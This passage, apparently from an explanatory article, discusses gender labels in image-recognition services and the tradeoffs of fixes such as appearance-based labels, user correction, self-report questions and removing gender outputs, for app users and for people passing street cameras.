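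In another test, a face-detection model did slightly worse for people who use "he", partly because more of them were bald. Here too, knowing who was bald was more useful to an engineer than knowing their pronouns. But the researchers needed the pronouns to discover the gap, so feature labels cannot fully replace self-reported data.

Some visible features are less objective than others. Sony's team compared participants' descriptions of themselves with its own reviewers' descriptions of them, using a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1. For the two companies that supplied the self-descriptions, agreement was 0.94 and 0.96 on facial hair, 0.77 and 0.83 on hairstyle, and only 0.53 and 0.48 on apparent skin tone.

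Replacing gendered labels stops the vendor from making a claim about gender, but customers could still infer it from other attributes. For example, a shop that shows handbags to everyone with long hair and no beard is guessing who is a woman, by a cruder method than the vendor's.

### Removing the label

Google, IBM and Microsoft have all removed gendered outputs from their image services. Removing gender labels prevents a service from mislabeling people's gender, and a vendor can do it without finding out who is nonbinary. It is the only repair that helps everyone pictured equally, including people who reject gender categories.

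Katzman and colleagues note that removing gender labels also makes members of vulnerable groups less visible to anyone who wants to watch or attack them. But removal can cause erasure, as in their example of the suffrage march. They point out that identifying men as men, which descriptions often don't do, can draw attention to men's advantages. Removal also takes away information that many blind people want.

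Removing gender labels from a service's output does not necessarily remove gender from the system. A tagger could still return "hairstyle" mostly for women, as Google's did in the test on members of Congress. Audits would still be needed, and outsiders would need their own gender data to detect such patterns.

### App users and passers-by

Which repairs can help a nonbinary person depends on whether they are using an app, where they can answer a question about their gender, or walking past a camera, where they usually cannot.

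| Repair | In an app | In front of a street camera |
|---|---|---|
| Third label | Sometimes right, but may expose them | The same, with many false alarms about others |
| Correction by the user | Right if they answer in time and their word is on the list | No effect |
| Label that describes appearance | No claim about gender, but only two kinds of appearance | The same |
| Visible features | No gender word, though the customer may infer one | The same |
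| Question instead of a guess | Right if the form has their word or lets them skip | Possible only for a sample |
| No label | No wrong label | No wrong label |

A shop that wants to know who its visitors are could still use the fifth repair by asking some of them. If 400 randomly chosen visitors filled in an anonymous form, the shop could estimate the share of women to within about 5 percentage points. If 1% of visitors were nonbinary, about four of the 400 would probably be nonbinary, enough to show that the shop has nonbinary visitors but too few to estimate their share precisely. A camera that assigns binary labels could cover every visitor but would identify none as nonbinary. People who refused the form might differ from those who completed it, but the shop would at least know how many had refused.
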